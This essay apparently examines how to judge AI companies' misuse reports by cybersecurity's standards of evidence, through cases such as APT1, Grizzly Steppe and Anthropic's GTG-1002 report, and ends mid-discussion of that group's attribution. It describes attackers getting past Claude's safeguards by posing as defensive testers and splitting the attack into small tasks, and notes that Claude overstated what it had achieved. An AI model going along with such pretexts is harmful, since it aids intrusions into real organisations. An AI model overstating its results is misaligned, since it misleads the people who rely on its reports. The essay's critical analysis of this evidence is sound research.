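# Judging AI companies' misuse reports by cybersecurity's standards of evidence

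## Threat reports and why readers distrust them

A threat report is a published account of an attack on computer systems, or of the people who carry out such attacks. Security firms write most of them, and governments write some. They are part of threat intelligence, the work of finding out who attacks computer systems, how and why, and telling defenders. More recently, AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have started to publish similar accounts, called misuse reports, which describe people who used their models for hacking, spying or fraud and explain what the companies did about them.

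Outsiders have trouble judging a misuse report because the company that publishes it also holds nearly all of the evidence. Cybersecurity has had a milder version of this problem for years. *Six Years of Threat Intelligence* (2016), a conference talk, dates the modern era of public reporting to 2010, when Google disclosed that spies had targeted it and several other large companies. Security firms rushed to describe the attackers, and six years later they were still competing to publish first. The people who read their reports include technicians who want to know whether the same intruders are in their network, executives deciding what to spend on defence, and officials who may want to accuse a foreign government.

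### What an expert reader looks for

The most practical part of a threat report is its list of indicators of compromise (IOCs), technical traces of an attack that others can search for. An indicator might be a domain name, an IP address or a file hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies that exact file. A hospital that finds a listed hash on one of its servers learns that it has probably had the same intruders, and that the security firm did not make the file up. A malware sample, a copy of the malicious program, is even better because other analysts can take it apart and check whether it does what the firm says.

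Many reports also list the attacker's techniques, often using codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The list helps defenders decide what behaviour to watch for, but it is weaker evidence than a sample because anybody can copy codes from the catalogue.

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. An analyst can stop at identifying a cluster of activity, meaning break-ins that look like the work of one unidentified group, or go as far as naming a person or state. The more specific the attribution, the more evidence it needs. Expert readers want to see the reasoning and a confidence level, which is the analyst's statement (low, moderate or high) of how well the evidence supports the judgement. Much of that evidence is telemetry, the records that a company's own products and servers collect about activity on them, which outsiders rarely see. In *What's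 wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, ksthk complains that customers usually cannot tell how a firm reached an assessment, or whether the placement of its sensors biased it.

That leaves corroboration, which is support for a claim from a second source that did not get its information from the first, so ten newspapers repeating one press release do not corroborate it.

### The APT1 report

The best-known threat report is *APT1*, which the security firm Mandiant published on 19 February 2013. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for months or years, and APT1 was Mandiant's label for one such group. Mandiant attributed break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006 to this group and identified it as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

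Mandiant gave readers a great deal to check. It released more than 3,000 indicators, detailed descriptions of over 40 malware families, 13 encryption certificates the group had used, and videos of the intruders at work. But attackers who read such a list change their tools, which is why Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, described the decision to publish as "painstaking". Rich (2013), in *Mandiant Verifies, but Don't Expect the Floodgates to Open*, wrote that nobody had ever released this level of detail about Chinese state hackers.

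Mandiant built its attribution in steps. Between January 2011 and January 2013 it watched the intruders log in to their own attack servers 1,905 times. In 97% of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, and 817 of the 832 IP addresses they logged in from were in China. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served the Pudong district, where Unit 61398 is based. Finally, it matched the group to the unit by mission, skills, resources and location. This last step was a different kind of inference, because a keyboard setting can't be used to identify which Chinese organisation an intruder works for. The one rival explanation Mandiant considered, which it called unlikely, was that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

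Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, thought one rival explanation was far too few. In *Mandiant APT1 Report Has Critical Analytic Flaws* (2013), he argued that Mandiant should have used "analysis of competing hypotheses", a method from intelligence work. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with each explanation in a grid, and discards evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst then uses the remaining evidence to try to disprove explanations rather than to support a favourite. Under this method, the Shanghai addresses in the APT1 report would lose most of their value as evidence. Carr pointed out that Pudong has over five million people, and that another state could set up a business there and let China take the blame.

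After Mandiant executives spoke to Carr by phone, Carr wrote a milder follow-up. *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report* (Carr, 2013) accepted that the firm had looked at alternatives before publishing, though not rigorously enough for so serious a conclusion. It also listed mistakes. Mandiant had called Hebei a borough of Shanghai, though it is a province hundreds of miles away, and had placed about 2,000 staff in a 12-storey building that, according to Carr, was the unit's preschool. These mistakes affect the geographic evidence that the final step of Mandiant's argument relied on, but not the malware or the login records. The research firm Thinkst (2013) worried more broadly that if this became the accepted standard for blaming a state, competing theories about future attacks could all meet it.

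Mandiant's conclusion held up well. *DOJ's Summary of the Charges in the Chinese Economic Cyberespionage Case* (Chesney, 2014) reported on 19 May 2014 that a US grand jury had indicted five members of the Chinese military. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* states that all five were officers in Unit 61398 and faced 31 counts over intrusions at six American victims. An indictment is an accusation, and the announcement does not reveal how the FBI identified the men or whether it used Mandiant's work. Still, the FBI has investigative powers that no security firm has, and it arrived at the same unit.

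Even Mandiant's report doubled as advertising. Nick Selby, writing in the trade magazine CSO, credited it with pushing the whole industry to share more information, but added that it was no coincidence that Mandiant published just before the RSA conference, the industry's biggest trade event. Virus Bulletin's *Hundreds of APTs linked to Chinese Army department* (2013) also noted the timing, but judged the report far too detailed to dismiss as PR. That judgment seems right, because the evidence was good enough that the commercial motive did not matter much.

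### Norse and the Iranian attacks

Norse Corp was a Californian start-up famous for an animated map on which coloured fireballs flew between countries, each supposedly a cyberattack in progress. The data came from honeypots, decoy machines that imitate real ones and record who tries to connect to them. Norse said it had more than eight million of these sensors around the world.

In April 2015 Norse and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published a report on the growing cyberthreat from Iran. They wrote that attacks from Iranian internet addresses had risen 128%, since January 2013 according to The Daily Beast or since January 2014 according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian cyberthreat increasing* (2015). The US and other powers were then negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, and the report warned that lifting sanctions would give Iran money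 for more hacking.

Robert M. Lee, a US Air Force cyber officer who specialised in industrial control systems, had seen an earlier draft of the report. The draft counted 500,000 Iranian attacks on such systems in 24 months, of which only 47 were aimed at US addresses. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Security firm’s Iran report mostly hype*, Lee explained that the "attacks" were scans, which check whether a machine is online and what it is running. Machines on the open internet receive scans constantly. These scans came from places like Iranian universities and hospitals, and the "industrial control systems" they reached were Norse's own decoys. An IP address is also weak evidence of who sent a scan, since competent hackers routinely hide behind other people's addresses.

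AEI's *FAQ* (2015) replied that Norse had filtered innocent scans out of the data. But a decoy records only that someone tried to connect, and it is hard to see how Norse could tell innocent attempts from hostile ones with much certainty. The *FAQ* also argued that the usual standards of proof for attribution were "unnecessarily high" here, because so much of the traffic crossed equipment that the Iranian state owned, controlled or spied on. "They reached the right conclusions but for the wrong reasons," Lee told The Daily Beast. He did not doubt that Iran was building up its cyber forces.

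Nine months later, on 30 January 2016, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Norse had fired its chief executive, weeks after laying off almost 30% of its staff. Mary Landesman, its senior data scientist, told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that she had waited seven months for access to the company's data and then found little more than ordinary web server logs, though on an enormous scale. Stuart McClure, who ran the security firm Cylance, said that on a visit in late 2014, when Norse was insisting that former employees, not North Korea, had hacked Sony Pictures, he kept asking to see the data and never got it. By 1 February Norse's website was offline, according to The Register's *Is security outfit Norse Corp dead or just temporarily TITSUP?* (2016).

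The bad report does not fully explain the company's collapse. Most of the former employees Krebs interviewed considered the data sound but the product premature, and Norse Corp. disputed parts of his account of its founders' history. Lee drew the narrower lesson that Norse had mistaken raw data for intelligence, and that a threat intelligence firm struggles to recover once its peers have dismissed it as hype.

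### The howitzer app

CrowdStrike was a much more serious firm with a much better record. It had been the first to link the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee to Russia. In *Danger Close*, published on 22 December that year, CrowdStrike announced that Fancy Bear, its name for the Russian group it blamed for the break-in, had hidden malware in an Android app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim D-30 howitzers. The malware could reveal a phone's rough location, and so perhaps the howitzer's. CrowdStrike also said that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s, a higher share than of any other artillery piece.

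CrowdStrike took the number from a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea, who had taken the underlying data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that publishes yearly estimates of the world's armed forces. Kuzmenko and Cobus (2017), in *Cyber Firm at Center of Russian Hacking Charges Misread Data*, asked the IISS about the data, which CrowdStrike had not done. The institute answered that it had never attributed the drop in its figures to combat. It had revised its estimates and moved some units to another heading, mostly before the war began.

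The story ran on 21 March 2017, and CrowdStrike revised its report two days later. According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), CrowdStrike lowered the 80% figure to 15 to 20% and deleted the sentence suggesting that the malware might have contributed to the losses.

CrowdStrike stood by its core finding that the malware was in the app. It had published the file's hash and a rule for detecting the malware's traffic, and a spokeswoman said that others in the field had confirmed the indicators. But the app's developer called the report "delusional", and Carr, a regular critic of such claims, said that people outside Russia had obtained the malware's source code, which would make it weak evidence of Fancy Bear's involvement. Still, the claim that made the headlines and later collapsed had no indicators to support it. It was about a battlefield that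 CrowdStrike's telemetry did not cover.

### Eighty per cent of ransomware

The third case is about AI itself. In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and two employees of Safe Security, a security company, released a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) collected 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and wrote that AI "drives" 80% of them.

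The exact figure was 2,272 attacks, or 80.83%. A table in the paper lists eight criminal groups that the authors considered "AI-enabled", with the number of attacks by each, from LockBit with 815 and RansomHub with 548 down to Funksec with 74. These numbers add up to 2,272. The authors therefore counted every attack by the groups they had labelled as AI users, rather than only attacks in which they had found AI.

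The labels were also poorly supported. For Akira, listed with 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That was a forecast about a year the count did not cover. Elsewhere the paper gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

For months hardly anyone examined the paper. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who responds to such incidents professionally, later objected that real cases start with stolen passwords and unpatched equipment (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). Beaumont also pointed out that Safe Security sells an AI product against this threat, and that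 the paper did not disclose that its lead author sat on the company's advisory board. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the methods section, as TechRadar (2025) reported. By early November 2025 MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper, and according to Techzine the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

### What firms choose not to write about

A security firm's reports can all be accurate and still give a wrong overall picture if the firm writes only about attacks that matter to paying customers. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, looked for this bias by comparing public threat reports from security firms with those from independent research centres. It found that the firms concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and gave little attention to attacks on civil society groups, which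 cannot afford expensive protection. Checking the indicators in published reports will not reveal this gap, because unreported attacks have no published indicators. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide which banned users to write about.

### The AI companies start publishing

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft together published the first prominent misuse reports, on state-linked hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who had used OpenAI's models. Google followed in January 2025 and Anthropic that spring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's staff spot suspicious activity on Claude, investigate it, attribute it "where the evidence allows", ban the accounts, and sometimes share what they learned with governments and other companies.

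AI companies' misuse reports differ from security firms' reports mainly in what evidence the writer can see. A security firm usually works from the victim's side, where it sees the malware and the intruder's connections but has to guess what tools the intruder used on their own computers. When the security firm Volexity concluded in October 2025 that one China-linked group was using language models, it inferred this from signs such as the group's "nonsensical decisions" and the speed and variety of its campaigns. Volexity cautioned, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that no single piece of evidence could settle the matter. An AI company can read what the attacker typed but generally cannot see the victim's network, so it may know that somebody asked for a malicious program without knowing whether the program ever worked on anyone.

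Readers also suspected the new reports of being marketing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called Chinese state-sponsored, and labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's own model to run most of a spying campaign. When a US senator reacted with alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. In his view, Anthropic was frightening politicians into regulating freely downloadable models out of existence. Others saw the report as advertising, and one security consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value".

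LeCun wasn't neutral either, since his own employer had made its name in AI with freely downloadable models. More importantly, his argument is about motive, which Mandiant also had. It gives readers good reason to check the report, but it doesn't identify anything false in it.

The research and advisory firm Forrester makes the fullest case for the reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. Forrester concedes that they are marketing, designed to show that the company caught the abuse and stopped it. But it argues that security firms tend to admit flaws in their own products only when forced to, while AI companies are volunteering that criminals got past their safeguards. It warns that readers who dismiss the reports as hype will miss things that only the model's provider can see. Forrester also thinks it unfair to expect AI companies to write to the specifications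 of the top security vendors.

The point about admission has some force, since companies do not usually invent stories in which their safeguards fail. But a report that spies got real work out of a model also makes the model look capable, even if it embarrasses the safety team, and this weakens the point. The point about visibility seems to count against Forrester's plea for leniency. If nobody else can see what happened, readers need stronger evidence from the company than they would from a security firm, whose claims a victim or rival firm might be able to check against its own records.

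## Checking the technical evidence

To test a threat report, a reader first lists everything in it that other people can search for: file hashes, domains, IP addresses, malware samples, and detection rules, which are patterns that security software uses to recognise a particular kind of file or traffic. The reader also lists ATT&CK codes, although these describe behaviour and nobody can search a log for them as they could for a domain.

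Some publishers make their technical evidence easy to check. CERT-FR (2021), the French government's computer emergency team, released its indicators for a criminal group called Lockean as files that defenders can use to search old logs or watch live traffic. A report by the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future (2025) has an appendix of IP addresses followed by about 13 pages of other indicators.

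Next, an organisation can search its own logs and machines, and everyone else can search public repositories. VirusTotal, which Google owns, scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs and keeps the results, which others can look up by hash. The repository behind abuse.ch's *ThreatFox IOCs* (2025) lists each indicator with the date it was first seen, the malware it belongs to and a confidence level.

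If somebody uploaded a file with a listed hash to VirusTotal before the report came out, the publisher didn't invent it for the report. But anyone can upload a file, so the upload doesn't show who wrote the file or whether it hurt anybody. A matching domain shows that a machine contacted a server the attackers used at some point. A matching IP address is weaker evidence, since hosting companies reassign addresses and many unrelated websites can share one. Finding no match usually means very little, especially if the attackers had only a few dozen targets.

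### Why some traces expire

In 2013, shortly after Mandiant's APT1 report, the security analyst David Bianco drew the "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them.

File hashes are at the bottom, because changing one byte of a program gives it a new hash. IP addresses come next, since an attacker can rent another server in minutes, and then domains, which take slightly more time and money to replace. The traces an attacker's tools leave, such as an unusual file name or a repeated pattern in web requests, rank above domains. The tools themselves are higher up, because an attacker who loses one has to find or build another and learn to use it. The attacker's working habits, which security people call tactics, techniques and procedures, are at the top.

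Within days, a list of hashes and IP addresses may be useless for blocking attacks, while a description of behaviour can stay useful for years. AI may make hashes obsolete even sooner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

For checking whether a report is true, though, the ranking is almost reversed. A hospital can still search last year's records for an outdated hash. A statement that the intruders stole passwords and moved from machine to machine is hard to disprove because it would fit a large share of all break-ins.

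### Grizzly Steppe

A long list of indicators can also mislead people. On 29 December 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published Grizzly Steppe, a report on Russian hacking. They included a list of 876 IP addresses and asked network owners to look for them.

Many of the addresses were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through shared machines. Russian spies may well have used them, but so did many other people. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its systems and found that one laptop had contacted a listed address. The Washington Post then reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and the newspaper had to correct the story. The contact later turned out to have come from an employee checking a Yahoo email account.

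The utility did what the government had asked. The fault was in the list, which didn't give network owners enough information to distinguish addresses that only the hackers used from addresses that thousands of other people also used. Dates, confidence levels and a note on what each address was for would have prevented much of the confusion.

### GTG-1002, a report with nothing to search for

Anthropic published no hashes, domains, IP addresses, samples, detection rules or ATT&CK codes with *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), so readers cannot get past the first step of checking its technical evidence.

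Anthropic did publish a fairly detailed account. In mid-September 2025 it detected GTG-1002 using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations. The operators had built software that split an attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. They told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Claude scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators chose the targets and approved the important steps.

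Anthropic wrote that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions". News coverage soon confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an otherwise careful article, opened by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

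Anthropic did not explain how it validated the handful of successful break-ins. It acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude, and that Claude "frequently overstated findings", for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore poor evidence of one. Confirmation from the victims would be much better. Anthropic may have had it, since it notified affected organisations, but readers can't tell.

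The offensive security specialist djnn complained that little in the report was verifiable. In a post quoted by The Stack, djnn said such reports normally include domains, hashes to look up on VirusTotal, the addresses behind phishing emails, and the names of the attackers' tools. Djnn also asked how a defender should recognise an AI agent on a network, which Anthropic hadn't explained. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that defenders could do nothing with the report.

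Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf tools is also a reason not to publish their hashes. GTG-1002 relied mostly on free programs that professional security testers use every day, so the hashes would have flagged a lot of innocent testers, much as Grizzly Steppe flagged people reading email. But Anthropic also described dedicated servers from which the group ran its tools, and a system that received a signal from a target's machine when an exploit worked. Those must have had addresses, which would have been worth publishing.

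Anthropic did have indicators. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said Anthropic had not wanted to share them with the general public.

This is a reasonable answer for defence. A large cloud company that receives an attacker's address can block it for millions of customers, and the attacker doesn't learn from a public list which servers to abandon. Smaller organisations outside those circles can't search their own logs for the address and have to hope that a supplier does it for them.

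Sharing indicators privately doesn't help the public check whether the report is true, because readers can't see the indicators and don't know who received them or whether any recipient found a match. A recipient could partly fix this by saying publicly that it had found the same activity, without publishing any indicators.

### Did AI do 80 to 90% of the work?

If Anthropic had published everything djnn asked for, and a victim had found the group's addresses in its logs, that would be good evidence that the attack happened. But it would show almost nothing about how much of the attack Claude carried out, because a scan looks much the same to the target whether a person, a simple script or an AI model started it.

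To test Anthropic's claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, outsiders would need the prompts, the logs of what Claude did in response, or at least the method for calculating the percentage. Anthropic wrote only that "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the figure, without saying what it had counted.

AI's share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. The full report applies the 80 to 90% figure to "tactical" work, but it also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", and Anthropic wrote in its web announcement that AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". These are three different quantities. For example, the campaign included building the attack software, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and was done by humans.

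Time is one possible measure. In one of Anthropic's two sample timelines, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while the human spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86 and 99%, mostly above the published range, so Anthropic was probably measuring something else or including other work. The human share would be far higher if one counted only the decisions to go ahead with a risky step. According to the web announcement, there were perhaps four to six of these per campaign.

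When Anthropic announced the report on 13 November 2025, it wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first figure was hundreds of times too high. At two or three requests per second, a thousand requests take less than ten minutes.

Anthropic deserves some credit for marking the correction openly. The full report contains the lower rate, so the mistake probably didn't affect the percentage. But the lower rate is weaker evidence. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person to type, which supports the claim that the group had automated its use of Claude. Anthropic went further and wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model", but a script that sends Claude a fixed sequence of small tasks could reach the same speed while leaving the model little to decide.

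Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but raised a similar problem. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, she wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures. Anthropic could probably publish some of these with the dangerous details removed. Even a dozen redacted exchanges would let readers judge how much direction Claude needed.

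Klein's own account was more modest than the headline number. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and said that a human operator was still necessary. This seems more useful than a percentage, though outsiders can't check his estimate either.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security firm ESET said it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The sample was on VirusTotal, where any analyst with access could examine it. The program contained written instructions for an OpenAI model that people can download and run themselves. It sent the model these instructions and used the small scripts it got back to search, copy and encrypt files.

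The prompts were in the file, so nobody had to trust ESET about the role of AI. That kind of evidence was missing for GTG-1002.

But researchers at New York University, not criminals, had built the program for an academic study and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET had said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen the program used in a real attack, and it updated its announcement once the researchers came forward. Many journalists had written less careful headlines. ESET correctly worked out from the sample how the program operated. To show that someone had used it in an attack, ESET would have needed an infected machine, a ransom note that a victim had received, or records from a network where the program had run.

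### What Anthropic published later

Ten months after the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic was publishing indicators. Its September 2026 report has indicator sections for six groups that broke into systems or built malware, with headings for the attackers' IP addresses, domains, Telegram groups and the places they sent stolen data. The online version has no such section for GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic says targeted roughly fifty organisations.

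One case from that report shows how much a reader can do with the new indicators. A China-based studio, GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps and secretly used Claude to play many of the people on them. Anthropic listed four domains or subdomains, one IP address, one server name and two app package names, which phones use to tell apps apart. It also gave the month it observed the IP address, which would have helped readers of Grizzly Steppe. It gave the indicators specific to the app stores directly to Apple and Google.

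With this list, a researcher could look up who registered the domains and check whether the two apps connected to the same servers, which would help confirm that the network existed. These checks would not confirm that Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or that users met three AI profiles for every real person, because those numbers come from Anthropic's telemetry and from material the studio gave to Claude.

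The table compares these two cases with Volexity's report on a China-linked group.

| Report | What others can search for | Evidence of what the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Volexity, October 2025 | Published indicators | Inference from nonsensical decisions, fast tempo and variety of campaigns |
| Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Nothing | Request rates, activity patterns and two sample timelines |
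| Anthropic on GTG-15001, September 2026 | 4 domains or subdomains, 1 IP address, 1 server name, 2 app package names | Counts of messages and AI profiles, and a description of Claude's instructions |

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI instead used the ATT&CK framework to classify the behaviour of hackers who used its models, as The Stack noted. It also described some of the code they wanted, including basic programs for controlling infected machines. This kind of classification helps defenders plan, but they can't search their logs for it.

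The September 2026 report is clearly better than the GTG-1002 report, and it suggests that Anthropic could have published at least a few indicators in 2025. The evidence in the right-hand column has improved much less.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also tried to describe misuse in bulk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarized what the user had done, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

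The study is valuable mainly because it shows what ordinary misuse looks like. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. So most of them wanted help preparing an attack. GTG-1002, the famous case, was unusual, and a reader who knew only about it would get the wrong idea of how hackers typically use AI.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may be getting more out of AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about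 to map the techniques, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the accounts it banned.

Outsiders can check some of the arithmetic, and it works out. They can't recompute the scores, which depend partly on Anthropic's internal classifiers and threat intelligence. They also can't read the conversations to see whether the summaries were fair. Verizon used some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied that analysis, so Verizon's report doesn't independently confirm the results.

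GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, but this adds little independent support for the 80 to 90% figure. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for the group, and similar numbers for dozens of accounts with medium scores. They explain that GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques together on its own, and ATT&CK has no code for that. The top score therefore rests heavily on the same judgement about autonomy that readers of the original report couldn't test.

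MITRE, which runs ATT&CK, has a public page on the campaign with 26 technique entries. MITRE seems to have based these on what Anthropic made public, not on the underlying records, which only Anthropic could read, so the page would not be independent confirmation. The entries follow Anthropic's account closely, down to the type of software flaw in its sample timeline, and they all cite the same reference. The page also lacks three techniques that Guru and colleagues attribute to the group, including its use of SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer.

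## Checking who is blamed and how confidently

Indicators can show that an attack happened and that the same intruders attacked several victims. An analyst needs other evidence to say who the intruders were, and the kind needed changes as the accusation gets more specific.

The most cautious attribution is to a cluster of activity, where the analyst only has to show that several events belong together, for example because the same unusual file turned up at two banks. To give the intruders a group name, the analyst has to show that the same people were active over a long period, using tools or habits that other groups don't share. To name a person or an organisation, the analyst needs evidence linking them to the computers, such as a phone number, a payment or a photograph. To blame a state, the analyst needs evidence that it gave the orders, paid for the work or received the stolen data.

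Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer to show how hard the last step is. The attack comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man called George is controlling from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about something happening at the same American facility. Good forensic work might lead investigators to the computer in Greece, and other clues might identify George. But Lin points out that someone could still make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Technical evidence alone can't show on whose behalf George acted.

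### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies distinguish how likely a judgement is to be true from how good the basis for it is. Their rules are in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

ICD 203 gives analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a fixed percentage range. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. Analysts' confidence depends on the quantity and quality of their sources, their reasoning, and how well they understand the subject.

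Two analysts might both think there is a 70% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. If one of them relies on a single anonymous tip, their confidence in that estimate should be low, because the next piece of news could move it to 20% or 95%. The other can have high confidence in the same 70% if they have months of records from several good sources and are still unsure only because two groups behave very similarly.

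ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University reports that senior officials' questions showed they were confused by assessments that combined the two. ICD 203 also tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to explain any change from an earlier judgement.

Private companies don't have to follow these rules, but some have borrowed from them. The security firm Sophos defines "high confidence" in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*. Its researchers use the term when they have consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources and few gaps in what they know, consider deception unlikely, and have looked at alternatives. Sophos adds that such a judgement can still be wrong.

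### Grading evidence

Analysts often grade pieces of evidence on the Admiralty scale. A letter from A to E rates the source from reliable to unreliable, and F means its reliability is unknown. A number from 1 to 5 rates the information from confirmed to improbable, and 6 means it cannot be judged. The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can pass on doubtful information.

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes every step of an attack by four features: the adversary, the adversary's capability (such as malware), the infrastructure it runs on, and the victim. Each feature has its own confidence value, so an analyst can be sure about the victim and almost guessing about the adversary. Caltagirone and colleagues expect most features to be unknown at first, and the model helps analysts see what they are missing.

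Neither tool shows whether a piece of evidence distinguishes one suspect from another. A fact can be rated A1 and still fit every suspect equally well. Analysis of competing hypotheses, the method that Jeffrey Carr wanted Mandiant to use on APT1, addresses this. Richards Heuer, whose writings on intelligence analysis introduced the method, used the term "diagnosticity" for how well evidence separates explanations. The first step in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* is for people with different perspectives to list the possible explanations together, because analysts can't arrive at an explanation they never listed, and psychological research shows that people are poor at thinking of them all.

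### What Unit 42 requires before it names a group

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, published its rules for attribution in 2025. It starts with an activity cluster, which normally needs at least two related events. The events might share indicators or methods, hit the same industry, or happen close together. Analysts have to write down why they think the connection is more than coincidence, but they don't need to know who is responsible. They label the cluster by its apparent motive, with STA for state-sponsored, CRI for crime, MIX for both and UNK for unknown.

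A cluster can become a temporary group once the analysts are confident that a single actor is behind it. They normally watch it for at least six months, map it onto the Diamond Model, and examine details such as the exact commands the intruders type and how they configure their servers. They also check whether the victims simply had the same unpatched software, which would suggest the intruders attacked whoever was vulnerable.

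The third level covers named actors and countries. Here Unit 42 requires high confidence, multiple reliable sources, and several items of evidence for each of the four features of the Diamond Model. The activity should also span multiple campaigns, which makes it less likely that analysts have fallen for a false flag, an operation designed to implicate somebody else. A review board from several of the firm's research teams then discusses the findings.

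Working out who is responsible can take a long time. Unit 42 first wrote about a malicious program called Bookworm in 2015 but didn't finish linking it to a group it calls Stately Taurus until 2025.

The firm also sets default grades for evidence. Its own telemetry starts with an A for reliability, while an IP address starts with a 4 for credibility, which means "doubtfully true". An analyst can raise the 4 if, for example, the address is built into malware that is contacting it during a live incident. Everyone on the review board works for Unit 42, so readers still have to trust the firm to follow its own rules.

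### Why Anthropic blamed China for GTG-1002

Anthropic's full report on GTG-1002 gave no indicators and no reasons for blaming China. Jacob Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted. The group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't reveal.

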